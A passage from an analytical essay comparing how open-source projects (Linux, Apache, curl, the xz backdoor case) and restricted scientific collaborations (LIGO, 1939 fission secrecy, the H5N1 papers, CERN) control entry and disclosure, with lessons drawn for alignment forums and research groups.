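Dividing the platinum seats among rivals such as Intel, Oracle and Huawei makes it hard for any one company to capture the foundation, but large technology companies could still capture it as a group. A better safeguard is that Torvalds and the maintainers of each part of the kernel, not the board, choose what goes into Linux. A company must persuade them to accept its patches however much it pays the foundation, although many maintainers work for companies that fund the foundation.

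There is little evidence that either system prevents capture. Apache reports growing from 200 committers to around 3,000, and Linux has become indispensable to the industry that funds it. Companies and developers therefore seem to find both arrangements tolerable, but that doesn't show whose interests win when they conflict. Apache's votes on releases are public, so a researcher could check whether employees of the same company tend to vote together. But votes on whom to admit are private, and a company trying to capture a project would probably care more about those.

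### The xz backdoor

Debian had long feared trojans, and one appeared in xz Utils, a project Debian didn't run. Nearly every Linux system includes this small set of compression tools, which was maintained by one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The following year, several strangers complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases. The strangers had almost no other presence online and soon stopped posting, so they were probably sock puppets (fake accounts) working together to pressure Collin.

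In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz with a back door that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers through SSH, the standard system for logging in remotely. The code reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, another Linux system, but not the stable versions that most servers use. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in xz, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, warned Debian and a private mailing list of operating-system suppliers, and published his findings on 29 March.

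Open reading made this discovery possible, because Freund could examine the code without anyone's permission. But he became suspicious because of a slow login, which another engineer might have ignored. Jia Tan had also made the code harder to inspect by disguising the harmful part as test files and putting the instructions that activated it only in the release package, not in the public repository. We can't infer from one lucky discovery how many similar attacks have gone unnoticed.

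The Jia Tan case exposes a weakness in any system that gives people more access as they do useful work. Such a system tests for skill and persistence, and a patient attacker can have both. Jia Tan did more than two years of work before the attack. An alignment group that gave people access to dangerous models because they had written good papers would have the same weakness.

Debian's identity checks did not help, because its developers package software from thousands of other projects, each with its own entry rules. A requirement that a second, independent maintainer approve each release might have helped more, but xz had no one available to do this. Apache warns of this danger in its guidance, describing communities in which a few people work "virtually without review."

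### Excluding people by where they work

The University of Minnesota case shows how an attempt to exclude bad contributors can miss them. In 2020 two of the university's researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether Linux's reviewers would notice deliberately flawed patches. They sent the patches under invented identities, without asking the maintainers for consent. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group had sent some poor patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

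The kernel's Technical Advisory Board later identified five patches from the experiment. It reported that reviewers had rejected or ignored the four flawed patches, and that the fifth was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. This is reassuring, but the sample was very small and the board was assessing its own community's reviewers.

Volunteers also had to recheck 435 earlier changes from people at the university. They found 349 correct and 64 incorrect, including 25 that somebody had already fixed. Most of the rest no longer mattered. The ban covered the people who had made the correct changes, and it wouldn't have stopped the experiment, since the flawed patches didn't come from university addresses. Its value was probably as a deterrent. The university's ethics board had allowed the study because it decided no human subjects were involved,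 and the threat of a collective ban gives other universities a reason to review such studies more carefully.

Legal requirements led to another exclusion in October 2024, when Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen Russian developers from the file that lists who maintains each part of Linux. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said the developers could return if they provided enough documentation. Torvalds defended the change and refused to reverse it. Another senior developer, James Bottomley, then explained that people could not be maintainers if they worked for a company on a US sanctions list, or for one that such a company owned or controlled.

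Like NIH's limits on genetic data, this rule excluded people because of their institution. The developers lost their official role in judging patches but could still read and copy Linux like everyone else. An American foundation can't ignore American sanctions, but the project could have explained the rule before applying it. It didn't, so other contributors were left guessing who might be next.

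### A closed list inside an open system

Open projects still need to keep some things secret for a short time. If someone publishes the details of a serious Linux flaw immediately, users are exposed until their supplier issues a fix. The security project Openwall therefore runs linux-distros, a private mailing list for the makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of the system that people install. Its 20 member distributions range from volunteer projects such as Debian and Gentoo to those of Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft.

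Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out nine entry criteria. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation and, for at least the past year, must have fixed security flaws within ten days of public disclosure. There is no reason to give a slower distribution advance notice of flaws, because it wouldn't protect its users any sooner. Distributions that merely rebuild another one must show why they need early warning. Someone already on the list, or an unaffiliated person with years of activity on the public oss-security list, must vouch for at least one of the applicant's representatives. Applicants make their case on oss-security, where anyone can question it.

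Members may share a secret only with colleagues who need it to prepare a fix. They may not warn their customers or send them an unexplained update. If a secret leaks, the member responsible must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, and then investigate. Members must also help run the list. Ubuntu, for example, leads the testing of patches, and Oracle checks that proposed publication dates are within the limit.

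Openwall limits embargoes to 14 days and prefers them to be shorter than seven. Afterwards, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it, and the private messages may become public. Outsiders can then judge whether the members used their privilege properly.

The list received 57 reports in 2024, 79 in 2025 and 139 in the first ten months of 2026, according to Openwall's figures, but the median embargo fell slightly, from 7.4 days to 6.7. Some reports stayed on the list far longer than the rules allow. One stayed for 58 days after its sender requested 90, and the eventual public notice described it as "AI slop". A long gap between report and publication doesn't always mean the flaw was secret for that long, because some flaws were already public elsewhere.

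Other embargoes ended early. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag, a flaw that let ordinary users take full control of a Linux machine, and asked for a five-day embargo. The fix was already visible in the kernel's public code, with no explanation of why it mattered. Someone else noticed it, worked out what it meant and published the flaw, so the embargo lasted about four hours.

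A closed list also cannot help with flaws that nobody reports to it. Copy Fail, a similar flaw, became public in April 2026 without advance notice to linux-distros. The kernel team had published a severity score of 7.8 for it four days earlier, but it scored 167 other flaws that day, some as high as 9.8. In *CVE-2026-31431*, the list's founder, Solar Designer (2026), argued that the score was no warning at all. He also quoted the security company Qualys, which had decided to report kernel flaws only to the kernel team. Qualys valued the list's testing but found it too difficult to coordinate two groups with different rules.

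An embargo protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw. If outsiders have a fixed chance d of finding it each day, the chance that it stays secret for k days is (1 − d)ᵏ.

| Daily chance that outsiders find the flaw | Secret after 7 days | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| 2% | 87% | 75% | 55% | 16% |
| 10% | 48% | 23% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

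AI raises this daily chance, and several projects have shortened their embargoes in response. CPANSec, a volunteer group that handles security for the Perl programming language, cut its embargo from 28 days to 14. Its *revised disclosure delay* (2026) explains that many security specialists consider flaws that AI can find effectively public already. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its limit from 90 days to 30. It also reports that the Linux kernel now discloses flaws immediately if the report seems to come from AI. GNOME considers that policy extreme and unkind to maintainers, who may feel pressed to fix the flaw urgently.

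Alignment groups could make the same calculation when they find a way around a model's safeguards. If outsiders with similar tools would probably find it within a few weeks, a long embargo would mostly keep defenders uninformed.

### Machine-written contributions in 2026

According to the Apache Software Foundation, Apache's founders welcomed newcomers easily because they weren't competing for any scarce resource. By 2026, reviewers' time had become very scarce, because AI could write a plausible patch or security report in seconds that a person might need hours to check.

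The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 it paid people who reported security flaws, and these bounties led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. More than 15 percent of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. The project's founder, Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026. According to *The pressure* and two of his earlier posts, reports dropped substantially within weeks. From about March they returned without any payment, at roughly twice the 2025 rate, and were far better.

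The payments probably didn't fully explain the rise in reports, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, hadn't seen a similar rise. Curl also switched reporting websites when it ended the payments, which might account for part of the temporary drop. Stenberg had rejected another popular idea, charging reporters an entry fee, because international payments are a nuisance to manage and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

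By October, curl was receiving about ten reports on some days. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) explained that the project couldn't discard the machine-assisted ones because they were typically accurate, and ignoring a real flaw would leave users at risk. By then, a filter against AI would have rejected many people who were helping.

*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a policy under which the curl project began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public on 26 October, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Only high- and critical-severity flaws remain private. In recent years, more than 90 percent of submissions could quickly be judged less than high severity. The main risk is that a reporter might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it before a fix exists.

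The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, a change Stenberg (2026) announced that month in *Daniel's week*. The limit rations reviewers' time, much as a toll rations use of a shared resource in the theory of clubs.

Stenberg wrote that by mid-November people had filed more than 50 reports in public, and the AI company Anthropic had sent another 45 findings from an automated scan, five of which curl had confirmed as vulnerabilities. A week later Stenberg reported only eight new submissions, none of them a vulnerability. More than 200 people had contributed code in 2026, a record for the project, and public reports were giving newcomers more problems to work on. But a month is too short to judge the policy, and much of the record year came before it took effect.

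Other projects restricted outside contributions instead. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes all outside pull requests, according to InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026). Its founder told LeadDev that he mainly blamed misguided students but suspected that a few accounts were building credibility for a later attack. The terminal program Ghostty moved to an invitation system and requires a discussion before it accepts code, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* adds that Ghostty uses a vouching system and that OpenAI's coding tool Codex accepts outside code only by invitation.

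Vouching lets reviewers spend their time on people they have some reason to trust. But it is hard on able newcomers who know nobody, especially if they can't show what they can do until someone vouches for them. Jazzband, a collective behind 84 Python projects, went furthest in the other direction by letting any member change the code of any project. It announced in 2026 that it was shutting down, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*.

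In June, the web browser project Ladybird made one of the strictest changes. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, its founder, Kling (2026), announced that only maintainers could submit code, although anyone could still read it, report bugs and discuss the design. Kling had treated large patches as a sign of good faith because they took a lot of effort to write. With AI, they no longer do, and a single disguised flaw in a browser can endanger all its users. He didn't object to AI itself, which Ladybird's developers use every day.

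Apart from curl's, few results of these changes have been published. Tldraw and Ladybird now reject all outside patches. The wikis Hill and Shaw studied lost many good edits under a much milder rule, although flawed browser code can do far more damage than a vandalised page. Kling acknowledges that open-source projects learned whom to trust through patches, so Ladybird will need another way to find its next maintainers.

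## How restricted scientific collaborations control entry and disclosure

Most open-source projects let anyone read their code and limit only who may change it. Some scientific collaborations also limit who may read their results, either until members have checked them or because members think they are dangerous. Others turn people away for political reasons. These restrictions have held or failed depending heavily on how many other people could produce the same knowledge.

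### LIGO's duties and rewards

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors in Louisiana and Washington State that measure gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. Few other instruments can detect these waves, so outsiders would struggle to refute a false discovery. The scientists who analyse the data therefore do much of the checking among themselves.

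People join the LIGO Scientific Collaboration through their institutions. Under its bylaws (2024), a new group agrees with existing members on what it will contribute, then presents its plan to the collaboration's council and needs two-thirds of the votes. Every year, a panel compares each group's work with what it promised. Groups also pay fees and do a minimum share of the operations and infrastructure work. If a group's poor performance leaves its agreement unsigned for two consecutive reviews, its membership expires and its members immediately lose their right to be authors.

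In return, all members have free and equal access to the detector data. To become an author on the collaboration's papers, a new member normally needs to have belonged for about eight months. They must also spend at least half of their research time on LIGO, and at least seven hours a week (a fifth of a 35-hour week). Someone who does 12 hours of research a week and gives half of it to LIGO would not qualify, because six hours is below the weekly minimum.

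These duties work like a toll in the theory of clubs. Newcomers must contribute in return for what they use, so the collaboration has less need to limit its size. But like NIH's rules for genetic data, the system excludes capable people who have no institution.

LIGO members must share all their LIGO work with one another and keep unpublished results confidential. Before a paper goes to a journal, the whole collaboration can read it and an editorial board reviews it. Hundreds of specialists may see a draft, while a journal would use only a few referees. However, those specialists will all share the credit if a discovery it reports is real.

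### The false signal of 2010

LIGO's leaders tested its internal review by secretly planting signals. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Blind Injection*, a 2007 proposal, describes the aim as testing both the search for signals and the process of claiming a detection. The analysts agreed to the test in advance, but only a few selected members would know how many signals they had added, if any.

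On 16 September 2010 the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded a strong fake signal, planted to test the teams' search for gravitational waves. Scientists on duty quickly noticed it. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the teams estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They looked for instrument faults, asked astronomers to search for an afterglow and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. A separate committee rechecked everything, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. They learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when someone opened a sealed envelope in front of 300 people in the room and 100 more on video.

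Slides from LIGO (2017) argue that the possibility of a fake signal gave every scientist a reason to doubt their first impression. The exercise also led the collaboration to agree for the first time on its standards of proof. The analysts concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major, but the planted signal represented a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. The exercise exposed a mistake by the testers, who had used old software with an outdated model of the waves and a sign error in one detector's signal.

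The test didn't show whether members would reject a spurious event, because the planted signal looked like a real one and accepting it was the right answer. One success is also weak evidence of how often the process would miss a signal, although LIGO separately tests its search software with many simulated signals.

An alignment journal could run a similar test by planting papers with known errors among its submissions. It would need quite a few, because even if reviewers caught all of 20 planted errors, the editors could be 95 percent confident only that reviewers miss fewer than about 14 percent of errors of that kind. The reviewers should agree to the test beforehand, as LIGO's analysts did. The Linux maintainers who received deliberately flawed patches from the University of Minnesota had not agreed to be tested.

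### What outsiders found in LIGO's data

LIGO publishes its detector data, usually about 18 months after recording them. Outsiders can then repeat the 2010 exercise. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, a page in the public data archive, lists the times of the 2010 signal and of five other blind injections or tests from the same run.

In 2017 physicists at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen used public data to challenge LIGO's first real detection, from 2015. They argued that the noise in the two detectors was suspiciously similar. LIGO scientists and some independent researchers reanalysed the data and concluded that the detection was sound. In 2019 a team at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and other institutions searched data from LIGO's second observing run and reported six black-hole mergers that LIGO had not. The team estimated that three of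 these were each more than 98 percent likely to be real.

These cases suggest that even a large and careful group of insiders benefits from outside checks, because outsiders may use different methods and have less at stake. The delay before release gives LIGO's members time to finish their own analysis, and nobody can get ahead of them by building a similar detector. The same delay would do much more harm in AI, where a company might replace a model before outsiders could examine data about it.

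### How physicists tried to hide nuclear fission

Physicists in 1939 had a stronger reason for secrecy but much less control over the knowledge. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructed their attempt to keep it secret from letters and interviews. Researchers had just discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

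Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists to keep findings about fission from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. In February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was the only other one doing a similar experiment. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he proposed a private discussion among physicists in England, France and America. The letter said a cable might follow. When none came for weeks, the French assumed the Americans had given up the idea, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

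By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a more detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and even Fermi had agreed to accept a majority decision.

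Joliot refused because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists and his group feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. The French also doubted that every laboratory would obey a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees with little standing. An American news release had also given them the false impression that a key result was already public. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, attributes the refusal to a single letter in an American journal. Weart's explanation is more convincing because it draws on the French group's papers and recollections.

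In April Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. This persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Some scientists wrote to the German authorities about it, and another scientist warned the British government. The episode fits the unilateralist's curse quite well, since the French expected useful reactors long before anyone could build a bomb.

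### Why secrecy worked in 1940

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin succeeded the following year. He chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, an established scientific body, and asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee circulated the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Their authors would eventually get to publish them, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. According to Smyth, the arrangement was purely voluntary and very successful at preventing publication.

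Breit had several advantages that Szilard lacked. By mid-1940 Germany was defeating France, so few American physicists still needed persuading. Scientists in the warring countries had already stopped publishing on fission. Breit also had an official position, and he needed to persuade only a few editors because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, the *Physical Review*.

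One of the most valuable secrets was Fermi's measurement of how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons. It showed that carbon could be used in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually asked him to. German scientists later got the wrong figure for carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But nobody knows whether the Germans would have trusted an American figure over their own, or could have built a bomb in time if they had.

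Secrecy wasn't complete. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step in producing plutonium, a bomb material, because they hadn't seen the connection with fission. Withholding papers also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### The bird flu papers of 2011

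In 2011 biologists faced a similar decision without a world war to unite them. Two teams with US government funding had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common substitute for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team in Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier led the one in Rotterdam. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

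The teams submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*. In October the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. The board's 22 voting members and their advisers considered the papers for five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board then took the unprecedented step of recommending that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) reports that the editors would consider this only if researchers who needed the details could still get them.

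No system existed for sharing the sensitive details only with approved applicants. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress, explain that somebody would have had to store the details, judge applicants from many countries and stop them passing the information on. Scientists also share early findings at conferences, and officials can't easily suppress what an audience has already heard.

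American law exempts fundamental research from export controls, but research loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A review requirement meant to catch a few dangerous papers could therefore have forced some laboratories to get a licence before discussing their work with foreign students.

Secrecy also threatened the supply of viruses to study. Under an international agreement, countries share flu samples in return for some of the benefits of research. A WHO panel recommended publishing both papers in full, and WHO concluded that restrictions would probably make countries less willing to share.

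When NSABB met again in March 2012, the government still had no system for sharing the details. The board now voted unanimously to recommend publishing the revised Kawaoka paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the revised Fouchier paper. NSABB (2012) said the papers didn't appear to enable immediate misuse, and that knowledge of specific mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. One author had clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their noses or windpipes.

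The board didn't say how much weight it gave each consideration, so it's unclear whether the lack of a sharing system was decisive. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript," as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported.

NSABB couldn't have enforced either recommendation. The editors of *Nature* said they had made their own decision, based partly on an independent risk assessment, and that they wouldn't redact papers or limit them to selected readers in future. No misuse of the two papers has come to light since, but two papers are weak evidence of how risky such publications are in general.

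The US government also adopted a policy of looking for dangerous research before anyone had written a paper. NIH reviewed 785 projects on the listed pathogens and toxins and found 10 that needed special oversight. The government could watch those few closely and leave almost 99 percent alone. But the policy didn't cover privately funded research or unexpected results with pathogens that weren't on the list. In 2001, for example, researchers had accidentally discovered how to make mousepox resistant to a vaccine, which raised fears about smallpox, a related virus.

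### Managed access to hazardous biological data

In October 2025 *Science* accepted a system for restricting details similar to the one that had been missing in 2012. A team at Microsoft had found that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin to evade the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. The team worked in secret for ten months with these companies and others to develop fixes. It published the study only after companies had widely adopted the fixes, and it withheld the most sensitive data and code.

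According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers apply for that material by giving their identity, affiliation and purpose to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. The material is divided into several tiers by hazard, and the nonprofit can declassify it if the risk falls. Microsoft provided an endowment to run the system permanently and arranged for another organisation to take over if necessary.

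This system solves several of the practical problems that arose in 2012, but it covers only one study, whose authors wanted the restrictions. Microsoft described the system at its launch, before anyone could judge whether the committee makes good decisions.

Most broader systems are still proposals. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. Level 0 includes the vast majority of data and would stay unrestricted. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 4 includes measurements of changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. For especially sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure facility and receive only results that had passed a safety check.

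Experiments with AI models give the proposal some support. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When other researchers trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. This suggests that the data matter, but that leaving them out of a model achieves little while anyone can download them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore focus on data that scientists have not yet created. They acknowledge that some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will spread, which would make restricting only the higher levels less effective.

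*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes similar tiers for AI models. It would have developers fully release only the least risky tools. For others, a developer could let people use the model on its own servers without giving them a copy. The developer could then accept more users after lighter checks, because it could monitor them and keep safeguards in place, which it can't do after someone has downloaded the model.

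These proposals still have important gaps. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published that framework, said in February 2026 that it had not yet been demonstrated and that nobody had settled how much data to restrict. That month, one of Bloomfield's co-authors told Axios that developers were guessing which data to leave out because they had no expert-backed guidance (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). In May, Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposed a national managed access framework. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules complained about vague wording in a new US policy on such research.

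Restrictions could also do serious harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem when discussing the five levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would remove restrictions on a pathogen causing a major outbreak, but that would help only if officials acted within days. NIH took far longer than that to reopen its genetic summary data. Its newer security rules are also slowing research, as Michelman (2026) reports in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*.

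### CERN's break with Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, excluded people for reasons unrelated to the quality or danger of their work. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states decided to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024. About 500 people at Russian institutions lost their role in CERN's experiments.

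CERN's decision applied to institutions, as did NIH's limits on genetic data and Linux's removal of Russian maintainers. Russian physicists employed elsewhere could stay, and some moved to foreign institutions to continue. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which is formally an international organisation, although Russia hosts it and provides most of its budget. Ukrainian scientists objected to this exemption. It allowed physicists at the Dubna institute to continue when those at institutions in Moscow could not, regardless of their views on the war.

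The war also caused a dispute over credit. For about a year, the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator, delayed sending papers to journals because their members couldn't agree on how to list Russian institutions. They eventually named the scientists but not the institutions.

CERN could enforce its decision because it controls access to an accelerator that nobody else has. It didn't try to stop Russians from reading its results, and the experiments' papers remain free to everyone. The excluded scientists therefore lost less than those cut off from foreign research during the First World War. CERN, however, lost people who had helped to build and maintain its detectors. It is much harder to establish whether the exclusion put any useful pressure on the Russian government.

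### Which conditions hold for alignment research

Three conditions seem to have made restriction workable: few sources of the knowledge, expensive equipment and a body able to enforce the rule.

| Case | Other sources of the knowledge | Equipment | Who could enforce the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO's unpublished data | Very few | Very costly | The collaboration, through data access and authorship | Members keep the data until a planned release |
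| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Specialised but affordable | Nobody | One group refused and the plan collapsed |
| Fission in America, 1940 | Few that still published | Specialised but affordable | Journal editors | Mostly successful |
| H5N1 papers | At least two teams | Specialised but affordable | Nobody except the two journals | Both papers published |
| Work at CERN | None for the accelerator | Very costly | CERN, through its agreements | Exclusion with exemptions |

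Alignment research only partly meets the first condition. A handful of companies hold the weights of the most advanced models and the records of how they trained them, and can keep these private if their security is good. But many people can study models with downloadable weights, and a researcher anywhere may think of the same training method. An agreement to suppress such a method would resemble the 1939 plan, except that many more people could undermine it by publishing, as Joliot did.

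Equipment is also a weaker barrier in alignment research than in physics. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is making scientific ideas very easy to produce while physical tests remain expensive, so fields that can check ideas by computer may advance faster. Most alignment experiments run on computers, and theoretical work may need no experiment at all. Training a frontier model is still extremely expensive, but repeating a finding on a smaller model often isn't. Withholding a general method may therefore delay other groups only briefly.

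Enforcement depends on where the researchers work. A company can dismiss an employee who leaks a result or cut off a user who breaks its terms. A forum can delete a post, but the author can publish it elsewhere within minutes. Breit had to persuade only a few editors, but no similar group controls what alignment researchers publish online.

The H5N1 dispute suggests that a community that might need to restrict a finding should arrange how to do so before the finding exists. It needs somewhere to store the details, people who can judge applicants, and a date for reconsidering the decision. Breit's promise of dated publication is also worth copying, because researchers are more likely to accept a delay if they won't lose credit for the discovery.

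The companies that build the largest models best meet all three conditions, but they have commercial reasons to hide unflattering results as well as dangerous ones. LIGO commits to releasing data that outsiders can use to challenge its findings. A company could likewise commit to releasing the data behind most of its safety findings and, as Microsoft did, give the hazardous remainder to an independent body that decides who may check it.

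## Entry to alignment forums, journals and training programmes

Entry rules in most alignment communities serve mostly as quality control, because they have nothing like LIGO's detectors to withhold. The communities can decide whose work established researchers see and which beginners get a supervisor, but anyone they turn away can still publish online.

### Members who act as curators

The AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The team behind LessWrong built the new forum on that site's software and database, so every post on it also appears on LessWrong. LessWrong covers many other subjects, especially rationality (how to reason and decide well), and anyone may post there.

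AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* says that only members can post and comment without review or promote other people's work from LessWrong to the forum. Because members can promote others' work, an administrator has compared membership to being a curator rather than an author. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. The team is likely to invite someone only after several existing members are excited about their work, and it recommends first writing a lot of good alignment content on LessWrong.

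By August 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the forum, although it had at most about 100 members. Most contributors were therefore probably non-members whose work someone had promoted. An administrator confirmed that a few users did almost all of the promoting. One member said that they occasionally promoted a comment but had never promoted anyone else's post.

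The forum combines two of the five rights, contributing and judging, in a single status. Deciding what everyone else reads requires much more trust than posting one's own work. Apache grants such powers in stages, and the forum could similarly let a group of proven authors post directly but not promote posts.

### The complaint of 2021

In 2021 a doctoral student in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, published a complaint on LessWrong called *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied to join the forum three times without getting an answer. A co-author who was already a member knew one of the moderators and asked on the student's behalf. The student learned only then, about six months after first applying, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators noticed them.

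The pair published a long review of interpretability research through the co-author's account. The student appeared as an author but couldn't reply to comments. When the co-author asked about membership again, a moderator said that nobody was responsible for admitting people and that the team would be too busy to look into it for a few weeks.

The student also worried about the field's reputation. Candidates for professorships already avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks, and a forum that seemed closed to academics might make their colleagues take the subject even less seriously. Sending newcomers to a rationality site first could make this worse.

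An administrator apologised and explained that almost every researcher the team consulted while planning the forum had said they wouldn't take part in an open one, because the quality of most online discussion was so low. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular participants, so the team attached this one to a site that many researchers already visited.

The student had suggested trial memberships. The administrator answered that these would take more moderation than the team could supply, and that people who failed a trial would resent losing access. A submission queue had a similar drawback, since someone might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that the forum didn't want it. On LessWrong, the same author would at least get readers and comments straight away.

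The argument about researchers' preferences is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers were predicting their own behaviour and the team had presumably consulted the kind of people it intended to admit. The forum succeeded where others had failed, but it had both selective membership and a link to LessWrong from the start, so its success doesn't show how much either contributed. The objection to trials is reasonable for a small team, but the recommended route to membership is already a trial in practice, with no fixed length and no clear standard for passing.

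The two sides also meant different things by "closed". The student meant that outsiders had no reliable way to join the discussion, and the administrator that readers saw little poor work. The administrator pointed out that anyone could comment through LessWrong, whereas most journals have no comments. Another researcher in the thread came to agree that the forum was easier to contribute to than academic publications, but doubted that academics would see it that way, because anyone can submit a paper to a conference, while the forum appeared to accept posts only from members.

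In August 2021 the forum introduced a queue for non-members after all. The table compares the student's complaints with the rules still on the AI Alignment Forum's website in November 2026.

| Complaint | Current rule | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for membership get no answer | The forum promises to answer people who submit posts, but makes no such promise about membership | No |
| Nobody can find out the standard for membership | The FAQ describes it in general terms, without an admission rate or examples of successful records | Partly |
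| Non-members can only wait for someone to notice their work | They can submit directly and get a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence reason for a rejection | Yes |
| A non-member can't answer comments on a post they helped write | Authors of promoted work can reply to all comments on it | Mostly; an administrator promised a fix for co-authors |
| Newcomers have to go through a rationality site | Their submissions still appear on LessWrong, whatever the forum decides | No |

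The student had proposed the one-sentence explanation during the argument. The administrator had objected that giving feedback on every piece would occupy two or three people full time, so a single sentence was a sensible compromise. The student also had reason to complain about poor communication. The administrator received only one or two requests a month to promote a post and could have handled ten times as many, and even some members didn't know that the forum regularly promoted comments from LessWrong.

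Parts of the FAQ are outdated. A reader pointed out that its introductory reading list was out of date, and an administrator agreed, but the list still had the same four series in November 2026. The team's actual practice may have changed as well, and its estimate of 50 to 100 members dates from 2021.

### Machine-written first posts

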